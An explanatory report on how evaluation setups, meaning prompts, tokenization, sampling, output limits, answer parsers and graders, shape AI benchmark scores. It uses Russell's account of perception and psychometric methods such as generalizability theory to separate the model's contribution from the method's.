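# Telling the evaluator's setup apart from the model when measuring AI capabilities

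## What a capability score measures

A capability score summarises how well an artificial intelligence system did on a set of test tasks, usually as the percentage it got right. Developers, governments and independent laboratories produce these scores by running a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Most of these models are large language models, networks trained to predict the next piece of text, which enables them to answer questions and write programs. To run the test, someone has to write the instructions around each question, choose the software that delivers it, limit the length of the reply and decide what counts as correct, and each of these choices can change the score. People still commonly attach the score to the model by name, as if it described only the model.

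Benchmark scores influence purchasing decisions, public trust and policy, according to Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that policymakers and regulators also put growing weight on independent tests before a system's release. If a model does badly on a test of, say, hacking skill, its developer may conclude that it cannot hack and is safe to release, even though a better setup would have revealed the danger.

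In this report, the *model* is the trained network with its weights (the numbers that training adjusted) held fixed, excluding any prompt or software around it. The *evaluation setup* is everything the evaluator chooses. The *system under test* is whatever people use the score to describe, either the model alone or the model with stated parts of the setup.

Confusing the model with the system has measurable consequences. Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families through both the programming interface (API), which evaluators normally use, and the chat window, which the public uses. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and adjusting the API's settings did not reliably close the gap. Providers do not disclose exactly which version of a model answers in the chat window, so different weights may account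 for part of the gap. Either way, a buyer who takes the API score as a description of the chat product is relying on a test of a different system.

A model's *performance* is what it did under one setup, while its *capability* is what it can do under stated conditions, which nobody observes directly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition by Harding and Sharadin, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", and adds that a failed performance does not prove the capability absent. It is unclear what trying means for a language model. In practice, evaluators look for a setup under which the model does well, which they call elicitation. Some benchmark builders do not infer capability from their scores. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026), for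 example, presents its scores as observed performance and makes no claim about underlying competence.

### One question, from item to mark

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. The evaluator first chooses the item, which consists of the question, its four options and the answer key. Every implementation of GPQA-Diamond uses the same items, but items in other benchmarks can contain errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found that subtle errors in the German translations of a school mathematics test changed models' answers. A model can correctly solve a mistranslated problem as written and still score zero on it, because the answer key belongs to the English original.

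The next part of the setup is the prompt, the text surrounding the test item. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared the GPQA-Diamond templates in four public code libraries and found no common practice. One includes instructions to think step by step and to finish with a line giving the letter of the answer. Another has only the step-by-step instruction, a third specifies the closing line but doesn't mention step-by-step thinking, and the last requests only the final answer as a letter. Some also begin with a message telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. A model that writes out its reasoning may find a correct answer that it would have missed if it had answered immediately.

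The network receives a prompt as numbers. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments or single characters, and each token has its own number. One common way to run a multiple-choice test is to end the prompt with "Answer:" and check which option letter the model rates as the most probable next token. The evaluator must decide whether the space after the colon belongs to the prompt or to the letter, since "D" and " D" are different tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) ran 15 models both ways and found differences in accuracy of up to 11%. If the item includes a picture, the software typically resizes it and cuts it into patches, small squares that serve as tokens. Shrinking a chart too far makes its axis labels unreadable before the model receives it.

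A model's score can depend on who runs it, which is often an outside company. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. One reason is quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Because this changes the weights, two scores under one model name may come from slightly different networks. Epoch AI also found a provider that did not receive the setting for how much the model should reason, so all three levels gave the same performance.

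For each token of its reply, the model assigns probabilities to the possible tokens, and the sampling settings determine how the software picks one. At temperature zero, the software picks the most probable token; at higher temperatures, it picks less probable ones more often. The default temperatures in the libraries that Epoch AI compared are 0, 0.5 and 1.0. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model, gpt-oss, its average score on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score near 77% has a standard error of about three points, and Epoch AI could not distinguish the differences from chance.

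The evaluator also decides which tools the model may use. A calculator could prevent an arithmetic error, and a web search could find the answer key. On programming tests, where the model acts as an agent over many steps, the surrounding software supplies the tools. Epoch AI reports that changing this software alone can move a score by 11 to 15%.

The output limit, the maximum number of tokens in the reply, also affects the score. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and if they reach the limit first, the marker finds no answer and usually gives a zero. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested an unmodified 4-billion-parameter model with limits of about 8,000 and 2,048 tokens. Average accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9% with the lower limit, which 93.3% of attempts reached. A generous limit barely distorts the score. In *Inference for Reasoning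 Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none, and in a companion test, limits of 1,024 and 4,096 gave matching results on more than 99% of items.

A program now has to find the answer in the reply, and most do so by searching for a fixed pattern, such as the words "Final answer:" followed by a letter or number. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with marking by a language model whose verdicts agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On open-ended mathematics, pattern matching scored Llama-3 70B 30.4 points too low, and 29.0 of those points came from replies that the program could not parse. Following a format is a skill, but not the one a mathematics test is meant to measure. Parsers can also fail on correctly formatted numbers. The one examined in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*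 assumed a full stop as the decimal point, which French and German writers do not use.

Finally, a scoring rule turns the extracted answer into a mark. A second language model often grades free-form answers, and the choice of that model affects the mark. So does the way the evaluator counts repeated attempts. A model that solves an item on one try in four earns a quarter of the mark if the evaluator averages the tries, and the full mark if any success counts.

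These steps depend on one another. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tried several wordings on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Four of them gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt effects accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the overall score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which led to long replies, many of them cut off at the output limit. Messing excluded this wording because counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%. Scores can vary even more when several choices are combined. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the same model can score anywhere from near zero to about 90%, depending on the question format, whether it is asked to reason step by step, and the permitted length.

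### Noise, uniform shifts and interactions

Different kinds of variation in scores need different remedies. Random noise is the variation that remains when the evaluator changes nothing. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, it persists even at temperature zero because providers process requests in batches whose make-up varies. Evaluators can average it out by using more questions and repeating trials.

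The evaluator's setup can also shift every model's score by the same amount. If a lenient grader adds five points to each score, the ranking doesn't change, but the scores are all too high. This doesn't matter to a buyer choosing between models, but it is a serious problem for anyone who has set a score at which a model counts as dangerous.

In an interaction, the effect of the setup differs from model to model. Suppose two models take the same test under two prompts, with these invented scores:

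| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 65 | 75 | 70 |

Switching from prompt 1 to prompt 2 lowers model A's score from 80 to 60 and raises model B's from 65 to 75. A leads by 15 points under prompt 1, B leads by 15 under prompt 2, and they tie when the two prompts are averaged. If the switch had lowered both scores by 20 points, A would have kept its lead. The average effect of the switch is a loss of five points, but neither model's score changed by that amount, so no single correction applied to both models can remove the prompt's effect.

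Asking more questions does not correct for the choice of prompt. An evaluator who uses only prompt 1 and gives each model its own random draw of 100 questions will find A ahead by about 15 points, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 12 points. With 10,000 questions each, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points. The evaluator can then be nearly certain that the models are not tied, even though they are tied across the two prompts. Messing found the same problem in simulations built on real data, in which language models judged pairs of chatbot replies. The 95% confidence intervals computed from a single judge and a single prompt did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time.

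Model B is better for a product that will always use prompt 2. If the question is what each model can do at its best, A is ahead, 80 to 75, at least until someone finds a better prompt for B. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts either holding prompts constant or fitting them to each model, depending on what evaluators want to learn, as long as the scoring criteria stay the same. Evaluators who fit prompts should do it on different questions from the ones used for the final score, because otherwise the chosen prompt may have scored best only by chance.

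The table also contains a confound if each developer tests its own model, A's with prompt 1 and B's with prompt 2. The published scores are then 80 and 75, and because the prompt changes along with the model, readers can mistake the prompt's effect for the model's. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats the model as the treatment, the mark as the outcome and the prompt as the confounder. Giving both models the same prompt removes the confound, but the interaction remains because the choice of prompt still determines which model scores higher.

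Real reversals are usually smaller than the invented one. In *Mind the Gap*, attaching the space to the answer letter raised Llama 3.1 70B Instruct from 82.31% to 82.60% on MMLU and Qwen 2.5 72B from 81.93% to 83.24%, which put Qwen ahead. On the same test, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-27B beats Qwen-3-32B when answers are marked by pattern matching but loses to it when people or a language model mark them. The same output limit can affect models just as unevenly. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B ran out of room on 59.7% of GPQA questions and LLaMA-3.3 70B on 0.5%.

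*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a study of language models as graders of other models' tool use, found that changing the temperature moved one grader's results by at most 0.6 points, while changing the prompt format moved them by more than 5. The size of the format effect varied with the pair of grader and graded model, and on hard queries its direction did too.

Some rankings hold up when the evaluator's setup changes. When *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) rescored a set of Korean answers with a better extraction program, the old and new rankings correlated at 0.99. Evaluators have to check whether a given choice matters, but *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) observes that most evaluators in legal AI neither test for interactions nor report them.

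### Questions seen in training

Benchmark questions circulate on the web, and developers train models on web text, so a model may have already seen the test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares this to a student who receives the question paper before the exam, and treats current scores as a mixture of memorisation, generalisation and reliance on surface patterns. This contamination is in the model's weights, so it remains whichever setup the evaluator uses.

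An agent may earn an undeserved score by finding the answer key online during the test, just as a model may by having seen the answers in training. Finding the key online is a fault in the setup, because the evaluator can turn off search and test the same weights again. The evaluator can't turn off what a model absorbed in training, so the remedy is to use questions it cannot have seen. PYMNTS reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started a programme that tests models on data withheld from them beforehand.

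Evaluators without secret questions can rewrite the public ones. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) proposes checking whether a gain in score remains when parts of the items are deleted, reworded or perturbed. If model A loses 15 points on the reworded items and model B loses 2, the effect of rewording depends on the model. A may have seen the original items during training, or it may cope badly with the new wording, and the four scores alone are not enough to tell which.

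## Russell on why observers of the same thing differ

Two people who look at the same object often report different things. The cause may lie in the light that reaches them, in their eyes or in what each has learned. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1927) tried to classify these causes in *Philosophy*, published in Britain as *An Outline of Philosophy*. His classification is useful for interpreting test scores because an evaluator, like Russell's observers, sees only the end of a chain of events that began elsewhere. Russell wrote about people, cameras and laboratory animals, and the applications to language models below are not his.

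In Russell's account, seeing a chair is the last event in a series. Light leaves the chair, crosses the air and strikes the eye. A current then runs along the optic nerve to the brain, where an event occurs that he calls a percept. Every step affects the result, so grass looks blue through blue spectacles and the sun looks red in a London fog. Russell (1914), in *The Relation of Sense-Data to Physics*, had already treated the viewer's sense organs, nerves and brain the same way as the fog and the spectacles. The same table looks rectangular to one person and lopsided to another, or brown from one chair and white from another where it reflects the light. He thought it arbitrary to call any one of these appearances the table.

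### Three places where an error can start

In chapter XVI, Russell sorts errors of sight by where they begin. A mirage or a reflection begins in the outside world, and a photographic plate would record it too. The little black dots that he blames on a disordered liver begin in the body but outside the brain. Dreams begin in the brain. He gives a parallel list of sources of error in chapter XII: the medium between the object and the body, an unusual state of the body, and a temporary or permanent abnormality in the brain.

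The experience itself is still real. During an illness, Russell took so much quinine that his hearing became oversensitive, and when a nurse rustled a newspaper he thought she was spilling coal on the floor. He was wrong about the coal but right that he had heard a loud noise. Similarly, when a test score is odd, the model did produce those outputs, even if the evaluator has the wrong explanation for them.

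Russell also distinguishes mistakes from vagueness. Someone who sees a man a quarter of a mile away can tell that it is a man but not who he is, which is vague but correct. Someone who sees double and believes there are two men has made a mistake. In the invented example of two models and two prompts, "model A scores between 60 and 80, depending on the prompt" is vague, but reporting "model A scores 80" without mentioning the prompt can lead readers into a mistake.

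Each of the three places suggests a test. Testing the medium means putting an instrument where the observer stood. If a camera also records the mirage, the cause lies outside the observer. Testing the body means keeping the scene the same and changing the sense organ or its condition, for example by closing one eye or waiting for the quinine to wear off. Testing the brain means comparing observers who have similar sense organs but different histories. Russell explicitly states only the first test, but he gives an example of the third in chapter XVII: the smell of peat smoke calls up images of Ireland only in people who have smelt it there, and not in all of them. Past experience is a subdivision of the third category, since it shapes what healthy, awake people perceive as well as what dreamers perceive.

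The camera test shows where the misleading light came from, but this only partly explains an error. A traveller who knows about mirages receives the same light as a newcomer but does not walk towards the apparent water. The newcomer's error depends on both the mirage and the inexperience, just as model A's low score depended on both model A and prompt 2.

### What experience adds to sight

In chapter V, three men look at the horizon. One says he sees a ship, another a steamer with two funnels, and the third a Cunarder going from Southampton to New York. All three may be right, but most people would say the third man inferred the route and did not see it. Russell replies that the first man is inferring too, because without experience he would see only an oddly shaped dark dot on a blue background. He calls it "a hopeless task" to separate what experience contributes to an adult's perceptions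 from what it does not. The difference is one of degree. A child has to count the sides of a pentagon, while someone used to geometry recognises it at once.

Experience also affects the sense organs themselves. Newborn babies cannot focus their eyes or follow a moving light. If a loud noise has often accompanied a bright light, the noise alone can make the pupils contract. When a tyre burst near Russell and a friend, the friend thought it was a revolver shot and insisted that he had seen the flash.

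In Chapter XVII, Russell still offers a rough way to separate sensation from what experience adds. He imagines people with normal eyesight sitting one after another in the same chair in a dark room, facing lit pictures of two politicians from opposite parties, with their names underneath. The visual element that all their reactions share is sensation, while reading the names or thinking one man a fine fellow and the other a villain comes from experience. As a physical check, he adds that an image supplied by memory would not show up in a photograph of the scene or of the retina.

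This comparison reveals only the experience in which the sitters differ. If everyone who sat in the chair could read, reading the names would look like part of sensation. Russell therefore wants sitters who differ as widely as normal people can, and he admits that the division is still somewhat artificial.

Another test, from chapter V, is to take the object away. People avoid walking through a window frame because frames usually hold glass. Russell concludes that if they behave the same way when the glass is missing, they were not perceiving the glass.

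### What every seat in the theatre shares

In Chapter XV, Russell turns from errors to ordinary differences between viewpoints. In a theatre, people near the stage hear the actors more loudly and slightly earlier than people at the back, and those on the left see a different view from those on the right. A camera in an empty seat takes a picture with a perspective between those of the people on either side. The differences in perspective are therefore physical and would exist even if nobody were watching.

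Russell calls elements that are alike from all viewpoints "objective" and those peculiar to one viewpoint "subjective". An actor looks taller in a photograph taken near the stage than in one taken from the back, so his height in the picture is subjective. If four actors stand in a row in one photograph, they stand in a row in the others, so the row is objective. Russell says "the camera is as subjective as we are", and under his definition no single viewpoint is neutral.

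A coin photographed at an angle looks oval, but people who see it from that angle correctly judge it to be round because they have learned to connect sight with touch. This correction is so automatic that art students have to unlearn it. It would also mislead anyone looking at a coin that really was oval.

The lenient grader's extra points make the test scores subjective under this definition, like the actors' heights, but leave the ranking objective, like the row. The ranking reverses between the two invented prompts, so "model A is better than model B" is subjective as well. A statement about which model is better holds for everyone who repeats the tests only if it names the prompts.

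In *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell describes two ways of grouping appearances. One collects the appearances of one thing from many places, and the other collects the appearances of many things from one place, which he calls a "perspective". A league table is a perspective in this sense, since it shows many models under one setup, and so it hides the setup's effect on the results. To learn which features of the table would stay the same under a different setup, an evaluator has to run the same models under several.

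Coarse reports can make observers seem to agree more than they do. In chapter XII, Russell imagines a class of children looking at projected pictures of animals. Each child receives different light from the picture of a cat, depending on their seat, yet they all say "cat". To bring out the difference, he suggests asking whether a thumbnail at arm's length would cover the picture. A mark of "correct" similarly hides whether a model worked out the answer or guessed it.

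Agreement is also weaker evidence when observers share a source of error. In chapter XVI, twelve men watch a screen and say "now" when a light appears. Each receives his own stimulus, so "they saw the same light" can mean only that the twelve stimuli had a common cause. To show the value of such agreement, Russell calculates that if twelve men who each lie half the time independently testify to an event, the odds are 4,095 to 1 that they are all telling the truth.

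The calculation is wrong. Twelve men who each lie half the time are exactly as likely to be all lying as all truthful, so their agreement is no evidence that what they say is true. If each man told the truth two times in three, every witness would double the odds that the story was true, and twelve would multiply them by 4,096. Agreement is therefore evidence when each witness is better than chance and they err independently. Russell himself makes an exception for collective illusions such as mirages and suggestion. Evaluators who all use the same faulty answer key will likewise agree with one another despite being wrong.

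### The evaluator as observer of the model

In this direction, the model is the object, and the evaluator observes it through its replies and their scores. The prompt is like a lamp the evaluator shines on the model, and the output limit can block part of the view. The parser and scoring rule correspond to the evaluator's sense organs, and the evaluator's training and expectations correspond to an observer's past experience.

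Russell gives the example of a physiologist who forgets this chain. In chapter XII the physiologist watches light fall on someone's eye, and in chapter XIII he observes a living brain. He naturally supposes that what he sees is in that brain. But light takes a short time to travel from that brain to his own eye, and his seeing happens at the end of the series, in his own head, so what he sees is an effect of the other brain, several steps removed.

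The physiologist's error is a form of naive realism, which "identifies my percepts with physical things", as Russell puts it in a line quoted in Stubenberg's *The Place of Naïve Realism in Russell's Changing Accounts of Perception* (2024). An evaluator makes a similar error by treating a score of 40% in mathematics as something located in the network. The marking software produces the score, which may be several steps removed from anything the model got wrong. For instance, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues traced most of the marks that Llama-3 70B wrongly lost to replies the software could not parse.

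The camera test works here if a person takes the marker's place. When the software finds no answer in a reply, a person can read the full text. If the person finds no answer either, because the reply stops in the middle of a calculation, the answer was lost before marking, probably because of the output limit. If the person finds the answer at once, the parser is at fault.

An observer's expectations can affect the results much earlier, when he chooses what to ask. In chapter III, Russell remarks that animals in experiments have all behaved so as to confirm their observer's philosophy, and have even shown his national character. He says that animals studied by Americans rush about frantically and succeed by chance, while those studied by Germans sit still and think. He thinks this happens because investigators set problems that suit their philosophy, and animals respond differently to different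 problems.

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike put cats in cages with a door handle they might push by chance, and later investigators ran rats through a model of the Hampton Court maze. Nineteen rats averaged over seventeen minutes on their first attempt and about thirty seconds on their thirtieth. Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees in Tenerife, complained that animals could not solve such problems by intelligence. A maze shows how quickly a rat learns by trial and error, but it can't show whether the rat can do anything else.

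The remark about national character is a joke, and the evidence behind it is confounded by species, since Thorndike used cats, Watson used rats and Köhler used chimpanzees. The explanation still applies to benchmarks. An evaluator who believes that language models only recall facts may write questions that can be answered by recall alone, and will then observe recall. Adding more questions of the same kind would not correct this. Russell considers the different investigators' results compatible, and warns against trusting any one investigator to survey the whole field.

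### The model as observer of the task

Here the task is the object and the model is the observer. Calling a model an observer in this sense implies nothing about whether it is conscious. In chapter V, Russell calls a thing "sensitive" to a stimulus if it behaves noticeably differently when the stimulus is present, as a thermometer does. He says that perception, viewed from outside, differs from this sensitivity mainly in that living bodies learn by association. A chocolate machine responds to pennies but will never learn to respond to the word "penny". Language models do not fit this contrast between machines and animals, because training changes how they respond, even though their weights are fixed during a test.

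The medium now consists of whatever happens to the task before it reaches the model, such as a bad translation or the shrinking of a picture. The tokenizer and the parts of the network that process images correspond to the sense organs, and what the model absorbed in training corresponds to past experience. The same three tests apply in both directions, but they call for different experiments:

| Source of the difference | Test | Evaluator observing a model | Model observing a task |
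|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Put another observer in the same place | A person reads the raw reply | A person reads the exact input that the model received |
| Sense organ | Change the organ | A different parser or grader marks the saved replies | The same content arrives as text instead of a picture |
| Past experience | Compare observers with different histories | Evaluators with different expectations judge the same replies | Models with different training data take the same test |

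Suppose a model has to read the height of the tallest bar in a chart, which is 80, and receives no marks. The evaluator should first check the model's reply. If the reply is "eighty" and the grading software accepts only digits, the model read the chart correctly and the evaluator's observation failed.

If the model replies 60, the next step is to show a person the shrunken picture that the model received. If the person also reads 60, the fault is in the medium. If the person reads 80, the evaluator can give the model the heights of the bars as text. A correct answer then suggests that the fault is in how the model handles images, but does not prove it, because reading a list of numbers may be easier than reading a chart. All experiments that compare input formats have this difficulty.

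A correct answer also needs checking, for the same reason as the third man's report about the Cunarder. The model may have read the chart, or it may have seen the chart and its answer in training. To apply the window-frame test, the evaluator removes the picture and asks again. If the model still answers 80, it did not need the picture, though it may have worked out the answer from the question's wording rather than remembered it. Comparing models with different training data can help decide between these explanations, but not if all the models saw the same web page. The experiment with the politicians' pictures would likewise fail to isolate reading if every sitter could read.

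A person who doesn't respond to something may still have perceived it. Russell mentions people who sit through a conversation without any sign of listening, then go home and write it down word for word. Similarly, a model's wrong answer does not prove that the information never reached it.

Some parts of a test do not fit neatly into any of the three categories. An instruction to think step by step is part of the scene, but it also changes how the model processes the rest, as if a notice on the stage could change the eyesight of everyone who read it.

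## Measurement theory: dividing a score between model and method

Psychologists who design exams also find it hard to separate the influences on a candidate's mark, because it depends on the candidate, the questions and the examiner together. They instead test the same people under several conditions and calculate how much of the variation in marks is associated with each condition. Evaluators can do the same with models once they have decided what the test should measure and which prompts and questions the result should hold for.

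### Construct validity

A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence in a person or mathematical reasoning in a model. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that quality. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 and proposed defining a construct by its relations to other things, in a web of predictions they called a nomological network.

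*AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), sketches such a network for mathematical reasoning. A model's score should rise with its size and with training on varied mathematics. The score should predict whether the model can solve new problems and check proofs, and be separable from fluent writing and memory of particular problems. If a prediction fails, the test may be bad or the theory of the construct may be wrong, and the failure alone does not show which.

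A test can give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing. Truong and Koyejo imagine a coding benchmark with a reliability of 0.95, whose problems come from a popular tutorial website. The models that trained on that site score highest, so the test consistently measures their memory of it. Psychologists call this construct-irrelevant variance, which means that something other than the construct (the ability the test is meant to measure) systematically affects the score. A test can also cover too little of the construct, as when a coding benchmark includes writing short functions but no debugging.

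The Dutch psychometrician Denny Borsboom argues that a test is valid only if the quality it is meant to measure exists and differences in that quality cause the differences in scores. He rejects the idea that validity consists of accumulated evidence. Evidence can make people more confident that a test is valid, but they can still be wrong. This standard is hard to meet for AI, since nobody has shown that a single "reasoning ability" inside a model causes its correct answers. Truong and Koyejo also describe a more practical approach, in which validity belongs to a particular claim. Results on 500 multiple-choice questions may support a claim about performance, such as "model A outscored model B on these questions", without supporting a stronger claim about capability, such as "model A reasons better than model B".

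Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social-science measurement, and that AI researchers often go straight from a vague idea to a test. They separate four levels: the background concept with all its possible meanings, an explicit definition, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting measurements. One of their examples is regurgitation, in which a model repeats its training data. Before writing a program to detect copied text, researchers have to decide whether 30 repeated tokens count or only 50, and whether a translation counts. If these definitions are explicit, two teams that report different rates can check whether their definitions differ or one of their programs is faulty.

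Measuring mathematical reasoning has the same difficulty. Wallach and colleagues note that the benchmark MATH is presented as a test of problem-solving, while FrontierMath is presented as a test of AI's potential contribution to mathematical research. A model could do well on one and badly on the other even if neither test were flawed. They also warn against giving models tests designed for people without first adapting the tests.

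In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark builders handle construct validity. They screened the proceedings of leading machine learning and language processing conferences, then reviewed and annotated 445 articles. They call for better reporting standards and provide a checklist for new benchmarks, because a weak link between a task and the quality it is meant to measure can lead to unsupported scientific claims and misdirected policy. Their sample consists of conference articles, so it provides little evidence about tests that companies build and use privately.

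### Telling an ability from the method of testing it

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether scores reflect the quality being measured or the method used to measure it. An evaluator measures several qualities, which Campbell and Fiske called traits, with each of several methods, then compares the correlations between the scores in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

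Suppose an evaluator tests a set of models on reasoning and on factual knowledge. Each ability gets one multiple-choice test and one test with written answers, which a language model grades. These are invented correlations between the models' scores:

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, written | Knowledge, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 0.92 | | | |
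| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.90 | | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.88 | |
| Knowledge, written | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The diagonal shows how well each test agrees with a repeat of itself. The two tests meant to measure reasoning correlate at only 0.40, and the two meant to measure knowledge at 0.45. Tests that share a format correlate more strongly even though they are meant to measure different abilities, at 0.75 for the multiple-choice pair and 0.70 for the written pair. A model's multiple-choice reasoning score is therefore a better guide to its multiple-choice knowledge score than to its written reasoning score.

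Reasoning and knowledge correlate at only 0.25 across methods, so most of the 0.75 correlation between the multiple-choice tests must come from something those tests share, such as skill at eliminating options. If it arose because models that reason well also tend to know a lot, the correlation across methods would be strong too. For the tests to pass, Campbell and Fiske required the same ability under different methods to correlate more strongly than different abilities under the same method. Psychologists call agreement between tests of the same quality convergent validity, and separation between tests of different qualities discriminant validity.

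In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to 56 capability and safety benchmarks and 53 models. They could not fill in a complete matrix because benchmark builders do not test every concept in every format, so they grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure and compared how they ranked the models. Knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as benchmarks of the same concept agreed with each other. A single underlying ability also predicted the models' individual answers nearly as well as separate abilities did.

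The benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal came in more than one format, so Desai and colleagues could compare the effect of a shared format with that of a shared concept. Both predicted higher correlations between benchmarks, but format had the larger coefficient (0.275 against 0.138). When they reduced format to two categories, graded by a language model or not, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted higher correlations.

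These figures are weaker evidence than a complete matrix would give. Benchmarks that share a format may also share a style of question, a source or a level of difficulty. Desai and colleagues also did not control for general ability, so knowledge and reasoning could look alike simply because strong models are good at most things. They do not take low agreement among safety benchmarks as a sign of bad tests, since a word such as "bias" may cover several different qualities.

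BBQ is a benchmark for social bias, but its accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. Its questions may explain why. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it associates strength with men or because it reasons badly, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

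### Measurement invariance

Comparing two groups also requires the test to relate to the quality it measures in the same way in both, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Models of equal ability must have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. Otherwise, a difference in scores may come from how the test works in each group.

Truong and Koyejo give the example of a mathematics benchmark with formulas written in LaTeX, a typesetting code. If proprietary models were trained on more LaTeX, they could score higher than open models that are equally good at mathematics. Deleting only the affected questions would help, so evaluators look for questions on which equally able models from the two groups score differently. This difference is called differential item functioning.

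To find questions that favour one group of models, an evaluator compares models with similar total scores. Suppose that, at the same total score, 80% of proprietary models and 60% of open ones answer a question correctly. The odds of success are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.7. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure combines these ratios across all levels of total score. A ratio near 1 means that the question works similarly in both groups. In their simulated example, Truong and Koyejo flag ratios above 1.5 or below about 0.67 (1/1.5). A question can also favour one group among weak models and the other among strong ones, in which case no fixed correction to the score will fix the problem.

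This check can't detect a fault that affects the whole test. One example is the output limit that cut off Qwen-3 32B far more often than LLaMA-3.3 70B. The limit lowers Qwen's total score along with its marks on individual questions, so the procedure would match Qwen with weaker models and might not flag any question as unusual. The evaluator has to change the limit to see the problem. The check also needs many models on each side, so it can't be used to compare just two.

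### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory divides a score into a true value and a single error term. In 1972, Cronbach and colleagues published generalizability theory, which gives each source of error its own term. The object of measurement is what the evaluator wants to compare, here the model. A facet is any condition that could have been different, such as the prompt or the set of items.

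In the invented table of two models and two prompts, the four scores average 70, and so do each model's own scores. Scores under prompt 1 average 72.5, which is 2.5 points higher. Model A's score of 80 under prompt 1 is therefore 70, plus 0 for being model A, plus 2.5 for prompt 1, plus a remainder of 7.5 for combining the two. The same calculation leaves a remainder of −7.5 for model B under prompt 1. These remainders are the interaction between model and prompt, and they account for all of A's lead under prompt 1.

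With many models, prompts and items, an evaluator can calculate how much each kind of term varies. If every model answers every item under every prompt, the generalizability coefficient is

Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mp)/n(p) + σ²(mi)/n(i) + σ²(mpi,e)/(n(p)n(i))]

The symbol σ² stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. The terms mean:

- σ²(m) is the variance between models, after averaging each over all the prompts and items that the evaluator would accept. This is the signal.
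- σ²(mp) is the variance from interactions between models and prompts, such as the 7.5 points above.
- σ²(mi) is the variance from interactions between models and items, which arises because some questions are especially hard for particular models.
- σ²(mpi,e) is the residual. It combines random noise with effects peculiar to one model on one item under one prompt.
- n(p) and n(i) are the numbers of prompts and items in the planned test.

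The coefficient runs from 0 to 1. If two evaluators each drew their own prompts and items and tested the same models, their scores would correlate at roughly Eρ². The formula leaves out shifts that affect every model equally, since they do not change the ranking. An evaluator who compares a score with a fixed threshold has to add the variance from these shifts to the denominator.

Suppose a grader marks each answer out of 20, and a pilot study gives σ²(m) = 4, σ²(mp) = 12, σ²(mi) = 2 and σ²(mpi,e) = 20. With one prompt and 100 items, the coefficient is

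4 / (4 + 12/1 + 2/100 + 20/100) = 4 / 16.22 ≈ 0.25

Increasing the number of items to 1,000 shrinks the last two terms to 0.002 and 0.02, but the prompt term stays at 12. The coefficient is then 4/16.022, still about 0.25, and no number of items could raise it above 4/16. With ten prompts and 100 items, the prompt term falls to 1.2 and the coefficient rises to 4/5.24, or about 0.76.

| Prompts | Items | Answers per model | Eρ² | Smallest detectable difference |
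|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.25 | 9.7 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 9.6 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.71 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.76 | 3.1 points |

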